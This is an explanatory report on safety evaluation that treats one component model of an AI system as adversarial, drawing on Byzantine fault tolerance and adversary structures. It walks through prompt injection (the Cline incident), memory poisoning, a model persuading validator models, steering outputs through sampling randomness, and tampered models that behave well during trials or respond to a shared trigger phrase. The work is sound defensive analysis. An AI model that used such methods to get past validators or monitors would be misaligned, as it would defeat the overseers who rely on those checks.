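# Evaluating a system's safety when one component model is assumed to be adversarial

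## What it means to assume one component is adversarial

Many AI systems combine several models with ordinary software. One way to evaluate the safety of such a system is to pick one part, assume it is working to cause harm, and measure how much harm the other parts fail to prevent. That part is called the adversarial component, whether or not it would ever misbehave in real use. The practice is older than language models. Around 1980, researchers in fault-tolerant computing were studying what happens to a computer when one of its processors sends conflicting data to the others.

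Something close to this assumption came true at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October, attackers who already controlled one engineer's computer used it and one of the exchange's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials in a theft that affected about $6.34 billion in digital assets, according to Binance (2026).

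The AI tool was one step in the attack and did not itself move the money. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, still regards it as the only new part. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he points out that none of the other steps needed a model, and that few people had asked what attackers could do with the AI their victims run. Any company with such a tool can ask in advance what the tool could reach if an attacker controlled it, and what would stop it. The company can answer without knowing how the attacker would gain control.

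### The claim under test

An evaluator tests a claim of the form "if component C behaves as badly as the threat model allows, harm H happens no more often than p." The threat model is the written statement of who the adversary is, what it controls, what it knows and what it wants. H has to be an event an observer could recognise, and p needs a unit. Even a rate of one in 10,000 requests permits an average of one harmful outcome a day on a system that handles 10,000 requests a day.

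In symbols, let S be the set of behaviours that the threat model allows C. The claim is then

max over s in S of P(H | C follows s) ≤ p.

Because the claim is about the maximum harm rate over S, a single behaviour with a harm rate above p makes it false, however well the system handles the others.

The probability that C really is adversarial appears nowhere in that line. Call it q. The overall chance of harm is

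P(H) = q × P(H | C adversarial) + (1 − q) × P(H | C not adversarial),

and the claim puts a number on the first conditional term while leaving q alone. Say p is 1 in 100. Someone who puts q at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at one half can both accept the claim. They will disagree about how much it matters, since the first expects C's treachery to contribute at most 1 harmful outcome in 100,000 and the second at most 1 in 200. For language models this separation is a real convenience, because estimates of q have so little to rest on.

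If the threat model is wide enough that S contains everything C could do, then S also contains C's ordinary behaviour. Both conditional terms are therefore at most p, so the overall chance of harm is at most p for any value of q. This bound holds only while the rest of the system matches the evaluator's description. The probability that it does, called the assumption coverage, needs a separate estimate.

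The claim being tested is that the system stays safe if component C is adversarial. A clean operating record is almost no evidence for this claim if C has never turned adversarial, because five years without an incident show only how the system behaves when C is not adversarial. A bad evaluation result, in turn, is no evidence about what C is inclined to do. If a team finds that its planner model could wreck a database, it has learned something only about the system around the planner.

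*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) sets a similar requirement. Its generals surround an enemy city, can communicate only by messenger, and must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must reach agreement "regardless of what the traitors do", however likely or unlikely treason is. The paper also requires that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. It concedes that this is hard to formalise, because it requires a precise definition of a bad plan, and does not attempt it. An evaluator of an AI system cannot leave this undefined, because H is that definition.

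### Components, interfaces and the trusted computing base

A component is any part that an evaluator can treat as a unit with its own inputs and outputs, such as a model, a program or a database. An interface is everything that passes between two components, including data, calls, return values and text. Text is included because a language model may act on a sentence that the sender meant only as data. A compartment is a part of a program that runs with its own limited permissions, so that whoever takes it over should gain only those permissions. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. These parts are called "trusted" only because the claim relies on them, and they may not be trustworthy.

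From here on, this report uses an invented system as its example. A company keeps customer records in a database and receives requests by letter. A reader model extracts the request from each letter, and a planner model turns it into a proposed database change. Seven validator models vote on the proposal, four from model family A and three from family B. Ordinary code applies the change once five validators approve it. Each model has its own compartment: the reader can open only the letters, the planner can look up records but not change them, and a validator can only return a vote. The code holds the credential for writing to the database.

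For example, customer 4417 sends a letter saying they have moved and want deliveries sent to 8 Quay Street. The reader outputs a customer number, the item to change and the new address. The planner looks up the record and proposes to replace the delivery address in that one row. Each validator receives the reader's output and the planner's proposal and compares them. Six approve, and one rejects because the address lacks a postcode. Six approvals are enough, so the code writes the new address and logs the votes.

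Let H be the event that the code applies a change not requested in the letter. If the system carries out a forged letter exactly as written, H has not occurred, so a company worried about forgery would need a second claim.

If the planner is assumed to be adversarial, it drops out of the trusted computing base, since the safety claim has to hold whatever the planner does within the threat model. The counting code, the database's permission system and the software that carries messages between the parts all stay in. The claim also depends on enough validators working to withhold approval from a bad proposal, but not on any particular one.

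The reader also stays in the analysis, because the validators never see the letter. If the reader outputs the wrong address, 18 Quay Street, and the planner copies it, seven sound validators will find that the two match and approve it. Giving the validators the letter would let them catch the error, but it would also expose seven more models to a stranger's text, and somebody would have to examine each of those new interfaces.

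The write credential matters as much as the vote. Binance reports that the attackers used its wallet-signing service to start transactions outside the normal withdrawal process, and that suspending withdrawals could not stop all of the outflow. If a forgotten maintenance script in the example system can also write to the database, the five-approval rule covers only one of the two ways to change it.

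*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that security research has done too little of this part-by-part accounting. Existing taxonomies mostly sort threats by type of attack, which doesn't help a designer decide where to put a control. The survey instead sorts 116 papers by seven layers of an agent's architecture, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. The theorem assumes that the layers have disjoint trust boundaries. The boundaries in the example system are less separate, since a validator sees the planner's output and can therefore catch some of the planner's errors.

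Chu also points out that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none does any damage alone, and this point carries over more easily. Ten small approved edits to customer 4417's record might add up to a change that the validators would have rejected as a single edit, and an evaluator who counts H request by request would miss it.

### Crash, omission and Byzantine faults

The strength of a claim depends on how badly C may behave, and fault-tolerant computing has a standard scale for this. A component that crashes produces no further output. If validator 3 crashes, the code receives six votes on every later proposal. In an omission fault, the component fails to send some of its responses. For example, validator 3 might vote correctly on most proposals but return nothing on one in twenty. A crash is the extreme case of omission, in which every response is missing.

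A component with a Byzantine fault, by contrast, may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different observers. Validator 3 might approve everything, or vote sensibly for a year and then approve one ruinous change. It might also send "approve" to the counting code and "reject" to the log that the auditors read.

Changing the assumed class of fault can reverse an engineering conclusion. Before 1980, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor. That is true if the processor simply crashes, but Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a processor that sends inconsistent information can defeat any traditional three-processor algorithm.

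Byzantine behaviour, in which a component fails arbitrarily, does not require malice. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a university lecture by Canini, lists software bugs and hardware failures alongside hacks as reasons a component might fail this way. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, applies the term to an incident at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 November 2020, which impaired its dashboard and API for six hours and 33 minutes. An evaluator who assumes that one component is Byzantine therefore also covers many accidents, provided they affect only that component.

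Guarding against an adversarial component takes a lot of resources. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce them is to assume something about the type of failure, such as the common assumption that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. They reject this assumption where a system needs extremely high reliability. For a language model, it is hard to defend at any level of reliability, because wrong answers are one of the most familiar ways these models fail.

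Even full protection against Byzantine faults does not ensure that a system's input is sound. Lamport and colleagues note that if an input device is faulty, their method guarantees only that all the processors use the same value, which may be meaningless. In the example system, the planner is the input device. A perfect message system would ensure that all seven validators vote on the same proposal, but that proposal could still be bad.

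### Average-case and worst-case testing

Average-case and worst-case tests can give very different results. In an average-case test, the evaluator samples inputs from something like everyday use and counts the failures, whereas in a worst-case test they look for the most damaging behaviour the threat model allows.

Suppose the company replays 10,000 old letters through the example system and finds two wrong changes. In both, the planner altered the billing address along with the delivery address, and at least five validators let the error pass. The average rate of harm is 0.02 percent. An adversarial planner could make the same alteration for every letter about a delivery address. If those letters are a third of the total and the validators miss the error each time, the rate rises to 33 percent, even though the validators and code are unchanged.

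Lamport and colleagues wanted processors to sign their messages so that a faulty processor could not forge another's signature. In one scheme, each message is a whole number M smaller than P, a power of two, and each processor has its own random odd number K. The signature is the remainder when M × K is divided by P. To check a signature, another processor multiplies it by the inverse of K, the number that, multiplied by K, leaves remainder 1 when divided by P.

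With P = 16 and K = 3, the inverse of K is 11, because 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16. Message 5 gets the signature 5 × 3 = 15. The check gives 15 × 11 = 165, which leaves remainder 5, the original message.

A processor that malfunctions at random and does not have K in its memory will produce the right signature with probability 1/P, which is 1 in 16 here and about 1 in 4.3 billion if P is 2 to the power 32. But a processor that can check signatures has the number 11, from which it can calculate 3 with routine arithmetic. A processor under hostile control could do that arithmetic and then forge every message, so the scheme's safety depends on which kind of failure is assumed. Lamport and colleagues proposed the scheme only for random malfunction, and say that against a "malicious intelligence" designing signatures becomes a cryptography problem.

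A mathematical proof can cover every behaviour in S. For models that read and write free text, evaluators mostly have to rely on searching, so a worst-case result is only as good as the search. In some AI evaluations, a red team, a group whose job is to attack, acts as a model working against its operators. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate of harm. If the red team's best attempt causes harm in 4 percent of runs, the worst-case rate is probably at least about that high, and it may be higher if there is a more harmful behaviour that nobody tried.

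## Choosing which component to distrust

Searching for the worst thing a component could do is slow, and few evaluators have time to do it for every part of a system. To narrow the choice, they can list the components with their permissions and inputs, mark those they have some reason to distrust, estimate the harm each could do alone, and then choose which to treat as adversarial.

### Listing and marking the components

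The list should record what each component is able to do, which is often far more than its job requires. Companies tend to grant an agent's permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign its work by task, which changes hourly. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that every agent therefore ends up with much broader permissions than its current work needs. The software project Cline had an agent whose only task was to sort incoming issue reports, but the agent shared credentials with the pipeline that released the software. A prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) compromised the agent and led to the unauthorised release of a package, affecting a tool with millions of users.

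An inventory based on job descriptions would probably have missed that agent. A safer method is to start from each dangerous credential and check what can use it. In the example system, this would reveal a forgotten maintenance script with write access to the database.

Evaluators need to trace inputs back to their origin. The planner never receives a letter directly, but the reader's output is based on one, and the records the planner looks up may contain notes that customers typed months ago. An agent's memory is also an input. Chu describes how a document retrieved during a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. One attack in the survey plants false memories using only queries to the agent, with a success rate of 98.2 percent.

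The evaluator then marks each component that reads outside content, comes from a third party or is hard to inspect. A third-party tool can be a problem even if it is never used, because its operator can hide instructions in the tool description that an agent reads. Some components are harder to inspect than others. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (Lim, Eyers and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took 11 person-years, whereas the Linux kernel has about 24 million lines. An engineer can read all of a short vote-counting program, but would learn very little from reading a model's weights.

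Suppose the company rents all nine of its models from outside developers. The inventory then looks like this:

| Component | Permissions | Inputs | Reasons for distrust | Harm it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Open letters | Letters from strangers | Outside content, third party, hard to inspect | Any change it can present as a customer's request |
| Planner | Look up records | Reader's output, customer records | Outside content at second hand, third party, hard to inspect | Any change that five validators wrongly approve |
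| One validator | Return a vote | Reader's output, planner's proposal | Outside content at second hand, third party, hard to inspect | One of the five approvals needed |
| Counting code | Write to the database | Proposals and votes | Few, since it is short and readable | Any change at all |

### Estimating the harm and choosing

Security engineers often estimate harm by "blast radius". *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) describes one way to calculate it, which is to draw a graph of permissions and collect every resource that the component can reach. This works well for the counting code but underestimates the harm the reader can do, because the reader's permissions extend only to the letters, while a false output from it can change any customer's record.

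Permissions miss this harm because the reader causes it by misinforming other components. *Permitted but Unauthorized* found the same gap by experiment. Software that blocked agents from exceeding their assigned tasks prevented most of the harm when the task was winnable, but an agent could still disadvantage a peer by misreporting the state of its own task.

To account for such effects, *HARP* (2026) proposes dividing the harm across the whole system by the harm at the components under attack. Suppose every wrong output counts as one unit of harm. If the reader gives 18 Quay Street instead of 8, the planner and all seven validators also produce wrong outputs, so the ratio is 9. A single validator that approves a bad proposal causes no other errors, so its ratio is 1. A high ratio does not always mean a lot of damage, and *HARP* warns that the most amplified attack, the most harmful one and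 the one most likely to succeed may all be different.

The component that could do the most harm can be a poor choice. In the example, that component is the counting code, and there is nothing to test because the safety claim is false if the code is adversarial. The reader is almost as poor a choice, because no other component sees the letter and so none can catch a false output. The company should record this as a flaw in the design rather than pay a red team to rediscover it.

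The planner is the better choice for a test. It has all three marks, it could do serious harm, and nobody can tell from the design how often five validators would approve a bad proposal. A single validator is a poor choice because it can do harm only when four sound validators make a mistake on the same proposal.

### Sandbox, safebox and mutual distrust

Choosing a component also means choosing a direction of distrust. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviews 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems and concludes that every trust model in the field is a combination of three: sandbox, safebox and mutual distrust.

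A sandbox removes privileges from an untrusted component to protect the rest of the system. A common use is to confine the part of a web server that parses requests from strangers. Lim and colleagues explain that a sandbox's controls apply to data and commands leaving the compartment. Sandboxing fits when an evaluator can identify the doubtful component and has reasonable grounds for trusting the rest. Testing the planner is a sandbox evaluation in which the planner attacks as effectively as it can and the evaluator counts what gets past the validators.

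Lim and colleagues describe when to assume that a sandboxed component is buggy, exploitable or malicious. For add-ons to an operating-system kernel, bugs are the main worry on a centrally managed office computer. Exploitable add-ons matter more if the user might install untrusted software that exploits their bugs. Malicious add-ons are a concern if an insider or a supplier might plant one. The equivalents for the planner would be a model that misreads requests, one that obeys instructions buried in a letter, and one that somebody has trained to commit sabotage.

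A safebox reverses this arrangement by restricting the whole system to protect one trusted part, such as a store of cryptographic keys. Its controls apply to whatever enters that part. This suits a system that is too large or obscure to trust as a whole but contains one small part that must not fail.

The counting code is an obvious candidate for a safebox, but the safebox can only support claims about what the code can enforce by itself, for example that nothing reaches the database without five recorded approvals. It can't prevent bad entries if all nine models are adversarial, because the validators will approve anything and the code will write it to the database.

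Under mutual distrust, neither part has privileges over the other. Engineers often use it between sandboxes, so that a fault in one does not spread to another. The two parts can run the same program, as in Lefeuvre and colleagues' example of a web server whose clients do not trust one another, where each worker process can have its own compartment. Similarly, the company could start a fresh copy of the planner for each letter, then test whether hostile text in one customer's letter can affect the next customer's record.

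All three models depend on a trusted computing base. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, it typically includes the processor and the software that enforces the compartments, and sometimes the compiler or the operating system's kernel. An evaluator who distrusts those parts too has nothing left to enforce the boundary.

### Why one component at a time may be too few

Testing the planner, the reader and each validator one at a time could still miss the most likely disaster, a common-mode failure, in which several components fail together from a shared cause. Four of the validators come from family A, so a proposal worded to fool one of them may well fool all four, and an attacker who found such a wording would probably reuse it.

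Researchers in distributed computing faced this problem when they began to treat attacks as faults. They usually assumed that at most t out of n machines fail at the same time. In *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring object that this implicitly treats failures as independent. An attacker who can crash one server with a network message called the "ping of death" can crash every identical server the same way. In *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, Desmedt, Wang and Burmester (2005) make the same point about the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread only to Windows machines.

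Similar software is only one possible cause. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, add physical proximity and a shared administrator. For language models, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) names a shared model family, prompt template or collection of reference documents, and would treat validators that have one in common as likely to fail together unless data justify a lower estimate. (How often models really do err together is a question for the later section on voting.)

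The dependence may also run in only one direction. Warns and colleagues describe a server whose clients download and run its code. An attacker who compromises the server can then easily compromise the clients, but not the reverse. The reader in the example is like that server because its output goes to the planner and all seven validators, while a validator returns only a vote and has no obvious way to influence the reader.

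### Adversary structures

An adversary structure is a list of the sets of components that might be adversarial together. Kursawe and Freiling (2005), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance on General Hybrid Adversary Structures*, give an example that no rule of the form "at most t components fail" can express: all the Linux machines may fail, or all the Windows machines may, but not both. The list also includes every subset of each set on it, since an attacker who could control a whole set might control only part of it. In practice an evaluator writes down only the sets that aren't contained in a larger set on the list.

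The theory comes from secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which participants who do not trust one another compute something jointly without revealing their inputs. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Hirt and Maurer considered an adversary who can take full control of the participants in any one set on a given list. They showed that perfect security is possible if and only if no three sets on the list cover all the participants. Fitzi and Maurer showed that the same condition determines whether Byzantine agreement is possible, meaning that the sound participants can reach a common decision by exchanging messages whatever the others do. Warns and colleagues note that the result is for synchronous systems, in which messages arrive within a known time.

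In symbols, let P be the set of participants and Z the adversary structure. Agreement is possible exactly when

A ∪ B ∪ C ≠ P for all A, B, C in Z.

The number three comes from the three-processor problem of Pease, Shostak and Lamport. If three listed sets covered everyone, we could sort the participants into three separate groups, each inside one of those sets, and have three processors each simulate one group. A protocol that worked for the participants would then let the three processors agree even though one was a traitor, which is impossible.

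The classical bound for Byzantine agreement, n > 3t, is the special case in which any t of the n participants may be adversarial. Three sets of t cover at most 3t participants, so at least one participant is outside all three sets whenever n > 3t. Seven validators satisfy the bound when any one of them may be adversarial, because three sets of one cover only three validators. They also satisfy it when any two may be adversarial, because three pairs cover at most six.

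Now suppose that either whole family may be adversarial. Validators 1 to 4 belong to family A and 5 to 7 to family B. The two largest sets on the list are then {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, which together include every validator, so the guarantee is lost. Adding validators from the same two families would not restore it.

A broadcast channel would not help either. It ensures that every participant receives the same message, so a traitor can no longer send different messages to different participants. With such a channel, and a negligible chance of error, Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, require only that no two sets together cover all the participants. The two families fail this requirement too.

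The company loses the ability to have the validators settle a decision securely among themselves. Its present design requires less of them, because trusted code counts the votes. A change needs five approvals. Family A has four votes and family B has three, so neither can approve a change alone, but either can block every change. If family A is adversarial, a single mistaken approval from family B lets a bad change through. If the planner also comes from family A, one shared flaw could both produce a bad proposal and supply four of its five approvals, so an evaluator should test the planner and those four validators as one adversary.

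The number of families needed to restore the guarantee depends on the task. Desmedt and colleagues colour each machine by its operating system and let the adversary take all the machines of up to k colours. If the colours are model families and k is 1, three of the adversary's possible sets cover three families, so agreement requires at least four. For servers that hold copies of the same data and may return false values, Malkhi and Reiter require that no four sets cover all the servers. If whole clusters of servers can fail together, one cluster at a time, they count each cluster as one member and require at least five clusters.

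### How long should the list be?

A sceptic will object that this exercise can make any system fail. Adding a set to the list can only make the covering condition harder to meet. All the models in the example probably learned from much of the same public text. If that is enough to put them in one set, that set alone covers every model and no design can pass.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, prove a version of the sceptic's premise. They list possible faults, record which reviewers each fault can reach, and find the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. In the example, the quorum (the number of matching votes required) is five. If the list contains only faults in individual validators, approval takes five faults. If a fault can also affect a whole family, approval takes two: one that reaches all of family A and one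 in a single validator from family B. If the list includes a false output from the reader, one fault is enough. He and Yu show that recognising another shared cause can lower this number but never raise it.

A set of components should go on the list because of a shared cause that somebody can identify, such as the same weights, provider, prompt or data source. Work by He and Yu requires a definition of how each fault starts and spreads, and an explicit boundary around the faults being considered. "They all learned from the internet" does not meet this standard until somebody says what the flaw in the training text is and which models it would affect.

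Setting a limit on the number of adversarial components still means choosing which ones to distrust. "At most two of the seven validators are adversarial" amounts to a list of 21 pairs. That list includes pairs with nothing in common but leaves out the case where all four validators of family A are adversarial, even though they share an obvious weakness.

Under a list based on causes, a system can even tolerate more adversarial components than under a simple threshold. Suppose the company replaced some of its validators so that three came from one family, two from another, and one each from a third and a fourth. If only one family can be adversarial at a time, the condition holds because any three families leave at least one validator uncovered. The system could then withstand three adversarial validators from the same family, whereas the classical bound for seven validators allows only two.

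The sceptic is right that no list is sure to be complete. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) warns that different identities, providers or prompts do not prove independence, and *Semantic Quorum Assurance* adds that even different model families may share sources of training data. Omitting a set from the list lowers the assumption coverage. A passing result must therefore be reported with its list, and anyone who believes the list omits a shared cause has good reason not to accept the result.

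A failing result is more practically useful because it shows which dependency to remove. In one of He and Yu's examples, someone proposes deleting a copy of a database that is still handling three queries, but one monitoring feed falsely reports that it is handling none. Three different models that all rely on this feed have the same false reason to approve the deletion, whereas models that check network traffic or the database's own records have evidence against it.

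He and Yu also simulated votes in which an action needed approval from two of three reviewers. When all the reviewers shared one corrupted source, three copies of the same model approved unsafe actions in 97.3 percent of runs, and three different models did so in 96.8 percent. Giving three copies of one model separate sources reduced the figure to 6.7 percent. He and Yu chose the reviewers' error rates, so these numbers illustrate the effect of shared evidence but don't measure how real models behave.

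The company should make its validators less dependent on the reader. Adding three validators would not help if the quorum stayed at five, since all ten would rely on the reader's output. It would be better to give three of the existing seven the letter instead of that output. A false output could then mislead only four validators, one short of the quorum. However, three more models would read text from strangers, and a letter written to manipulate models could still affect all seven validators, three directly and four through the reader.

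## Deciding what the adversary can do and know

Suppose the company makes that change and gives the letter to the three family B validators. An adversarial reader is then worth testing, because its false output needs a fifth approval from a validator that can see the letter, and nobody can tell from the design how often such a validator would approve it.

The result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes the reader can do and know. A system can withstand a reader that occasionally misquotes an address much more easily than one that knows the validators' prompts and can try 1,000 times.

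### Actions and goals

MAFTIA was a European project on systems that keep working after attackers have broken into part of them. *The Middleware Architecture of MAFTIA*, by Veríssimo, Neves and Correia, distinguishes arbitrary (Byzantine) failures from controlled ones, which have stated limits. A controlled failure assumption might let a component report false values but not forge messages, impersonate other components, collude with them, or send them conflicting information.

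The reader's main way to cause H, the event that the code applies a change not requested in the letter, is to give a false output. Withholding an output doesn't help cause H, though it would matter if the claim were that every customer's request goes through. If the reader could send different messages to different recipients, it could give each family A validator a different argument for approval. The company can prevent this by having the message software copy one output to every recipient.

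The reader's text also needs a length limit. The planner copies the new address into its proposal, so whatever the reader writes in that field also reaches the family B validators. With unlimited space, the reader could add a paragraph claiming that the customer has confirmed the change by telephone. If the code rejects any address longer than 60 characters, the reader has less room to persuade the validators.

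A limit that software enforces holds as long as the software works, but one that the evaluator merely assumes may fail as soon as an adversary tries to exceed it. Enforcement can also save money. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) describes GUARDS, a design for embedded computers in space, railways and nuclear propulsion. It uses four processors if they may fail arbitrarily, three if their messages carry authentication codes, and two if each processor checks itself and so fails only by crashing.

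The adversary also needs a goal. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) separates untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong result, from targeted attacks, which aim for a specific result the attacker has chosen. H is untargeted. A thief who wants customer 4417's parcels sent to a particular flat has a targeted goal, which is harder to achieve because most wrong addresses are useless to him. The company may care more about the thief than about a wrong house number, and could make a separate claim about him with a lower limit.

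Neither claim would cover secrecy. Seven validators could catch every false address while the reader leaked the contents of every letter. For this reason, *Byzantine failures and security* (Gärtner, 2003) warns against equating Byzantine fault tolerance with security.

### Knowledge, attempts and choice of task

Wang and colleagues vary three things an attacker may know: the other agents' responses, the rule for combining them, and the model that applies the rule. They concede that an attacker may rarely see every response, but include that case because it gives a lower bound on the system's security.

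The company should assume that the adversary knows the quorum and the validators' prompts. These change rarely, many employees can read them, and an attacker who lacks them can practise on a substitute system. In one scenario Wang and colleagues tested, an attacker who practised this way, with none of the three kinds of knowledge, caused wrong answers in 61 percent of tasks. The votes are easier to keep secret because nothing in the system returns them to the reader. But an accomplice who is a customer can check whether a change went through and report the result in the next letter.

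That feedback becomes more useful as the adversary gets more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, independent of the others. If the company receives 1,000 letters a month and the reader attacks all of them, success is almost certain. Suppose instead that the validators ordinarily reject a dozen proposals a month, and the company has the code suspend the reader after 20 rejections. The chance of at least one success before the twentieth rejection is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. The company can't set the limit much lower, because an honest reader would then often reach it.

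A reader that cannot choose which letters arrive can still choose which to attack. It could wait for a smudged house number, where even a validator looking at the letter might accept 18 when the number is 8. Anyone can post a letter, so the evaluator should also let an accomplice write some, which could include text aimed at the family B validators.

### Grades of adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers have standard names for several of these combinations. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can from what it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A semi-malicious party follows the protocol but picks its supposedly random numbers however it likes. *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) introduced this last category.

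A semi-honest reader cannot cause H, since all its outputs are correct, but it might learn things it shouldn't. A malicious reader could send false outputs, attack the message software or try to vote under a validator's name. The semi-malicious grade is harder to apply, because no formal protocol defines how to read a letter correctly. The system's protocol covers only the software around the model, which takes one letter, runs the model and sends one output.

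Protocols secure against semi-honest parties are typically quite fast, while those secure against active cheating tend to be significantly slower (Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi, 2022, *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*). Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a grade in between, for parties that will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. This assumption makes sense for a company with a reputation to lose, but it is risky to make about a language model, since there is little reason to be confident that the prospect of detection would deter it.

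Adversaries also differ in when they choose which parties to corrupt. A static adversary chooses before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary can choose during the run, after seeing some of the messages. Suppose the company had 70 validators and drew seven at random for each letter. An attacker who had to corrupt five of the 70 in advance would control all five approvals on about one letter in 576,000. If he could wait for the draw and then corrupt five of the seven, he would control all five approvals on every letter.

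If only the reader model could be adversarial, the evaluator doesn't have to choose which component to suspect, but when it was corrupted still matters. A supplier could have tampered with the model before delivery, or an update could corrupt it a year later. An evaluator can cover both cases by assuming that the reader model is corrupt from the first day and can behave well for as long as it likes. Under that assumption, good behavior during a trial period is not evidence that the model is safe.

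The threat model should cover coordination separately, because two adversarial components may be able to act together without exchanging messages. For example, copies of one tampered model could all respond to the same odd phrase in a letter.

### How AgentCrypt models a language model's worst outputs

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a J.P. Morgan system for keeping data private when AI agents work together. The paper shows how the semi-malicious grade can apply to a language model. Such a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and a random number selects among them, so whoever controls the random numbers can steer the output.

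Suppose the reader gives "8" a probability of 97 percent and "18" 3 percent. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, then outputs "8" if the number is below 0.97 and "18" otherwise. The wrong address appears about three times in 100 in ordinary use, but every time if an adversary sets the number to 0.98.

Karthikeyan and colleagues give the adversary this control and also let it choose the agent's input. The adversary does not control a layer of ordinary software around the model, which they call a wrapper. The wrapper tracks which data the model has seen and encrypts each output so that only people entitled to all of those data can read it. In one of their examples, Alice, a manager, is entitled to see Aron's salary, but an agent confuses Aron with Aaron and fetches the wrong record. The tool has encrypted that record for Aaron's manager, so Alice cannot read it.

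One security definition does not allow the adversary to corrupt the whole agent, including its wrapper. An agent that answers questions about a private database may have access to all of it, so an adversary in full control could take the data. The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary one that can fetch only the entries the adversary is allowed to see. The agent is secure if the adversary cannot tell which of the two it is dealing with.

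An adversary who controls only the random numbers does not quite have complete control over the model's output. They cannot make the model output "18" if "18" has a probability of zero, or if the software always outputs the most likely token and that token is not "18". Someone who had altered the model's weights could. This difference matters little for AgentCrypt, because the wrapper treats all outputs alike. The example company has no such wrapper, so its red team should write the reader's outputs directly.

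Karthikeyan and colleagues argue against relying on benchmark scores for two reasons. Any score below 100 percent means that somebody already knows an attack that works at least some of the time, and a perfect score would not show how the system handles an attack designed around its particular defences. They consider such benchmarks insufficient for critical uses such as healthcare and finance.

The demand for a perfect score makes sense even though a safety claim normally allows some rate of harm p. If a system blocks 98 of 100 known attacks and the other two work reliably, an attacker who knows which two will use them every time, and the harm rate will be close to 100% rather than 2%.

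The same reasoning applies to AgentCrypt's own tests. It kept data private in all 914 scenarios, but this is another benchmark score. The claim about worst-case behaviour rests on the design and its security definition, and it covers only data that somebody has labelled with the right access policy. It also doesn't cover whether the agents answer correctly, which they did in about 84 percent of the scenarios. Encryption like this would not stop the example system from writing a wrong address to the database.

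### Assumption coverage

A real adversary may have a power that even a careful threat model leaves out. How much this possibility weakens a good test result depends on the assumption coverage, the probability that the threat model's assumptions hold in the real system.

Let G be the event that the company gets through a month without H, and let X be the event that the threat model's assumptions hold, so that P(X) is the coverage. Take it as given that the reader is adversarial. Either X holds or it doesn't, so

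P(G) = P(G | X) × P(X) + P(G | not X) × P(not X).

The last product is the chance that the assumptions fail and the system comes through anyway. It can't be negative, so

P(G) ≥ P(G | X) × P(X).

Powell first published this relation in 1992 and wrote the last product as ε. An evaluator who has tested only within X has no evidence about ε and should count it as zero.

Suppose the company first assumes that an adversarial reader won't know the validators' prompts. Under that narrow assumption, testing supports a 0.999 chance of a month without harm. The company puts the probability that the assumption holds at 0.90, so the guaranteed chance of a month without harm is 0.999 × 0.90 = 0.899.

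The company then tests a reader that may know the prompts. The red team does better, and the score falls to 0.98. But the broader assumption has a coverage of 0.99, leaving 0.01 for surprises such as a stolen write credential. The guarantee is now 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970, which is stronger than before despite the lower test score. The risk of harm that the company must allow for falls from about 10 percent to 3 percent.

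No amount of further testing could have rescued the narrow version. Even a perfect score would have guaranteed only 0.90.

Both factors must refer to the same period. If the reader has a 99.9 percent chance of causing no harm on each letter, independent of the others, its chance of causing no harm across 1,000 letters is only 37 percent.

Coverage is also conditional on the reader being adversarial. Freiling and Armknecht, in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, quote Powell's original definition of coverage as the probability that a component behaves as assumed given that it has failed. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reader is adversarial, and an adversarial reader would exceed the threat model half the time. Coverage is then 0.5. Someone who forgot the condition would report 0.9995, because the chance that the reader is adversarial and exceeds the threat model is 1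 in 2,000.

Engineers can often measure figures like 0.90 and 0.99 for hardware. Freiling and Armknecht point out that the rate at which bits flip in memory does not depend on how the system copes with the flips. In security, an expert has to judge what attackers will do. That judgement can suddenly go out of date, and the defence itself may change what attackers do, since they may go elsewhere if it is strong or go around it if it is weak. Gärtner likewise finds coverage difficult to compute when the faults come from attackers.

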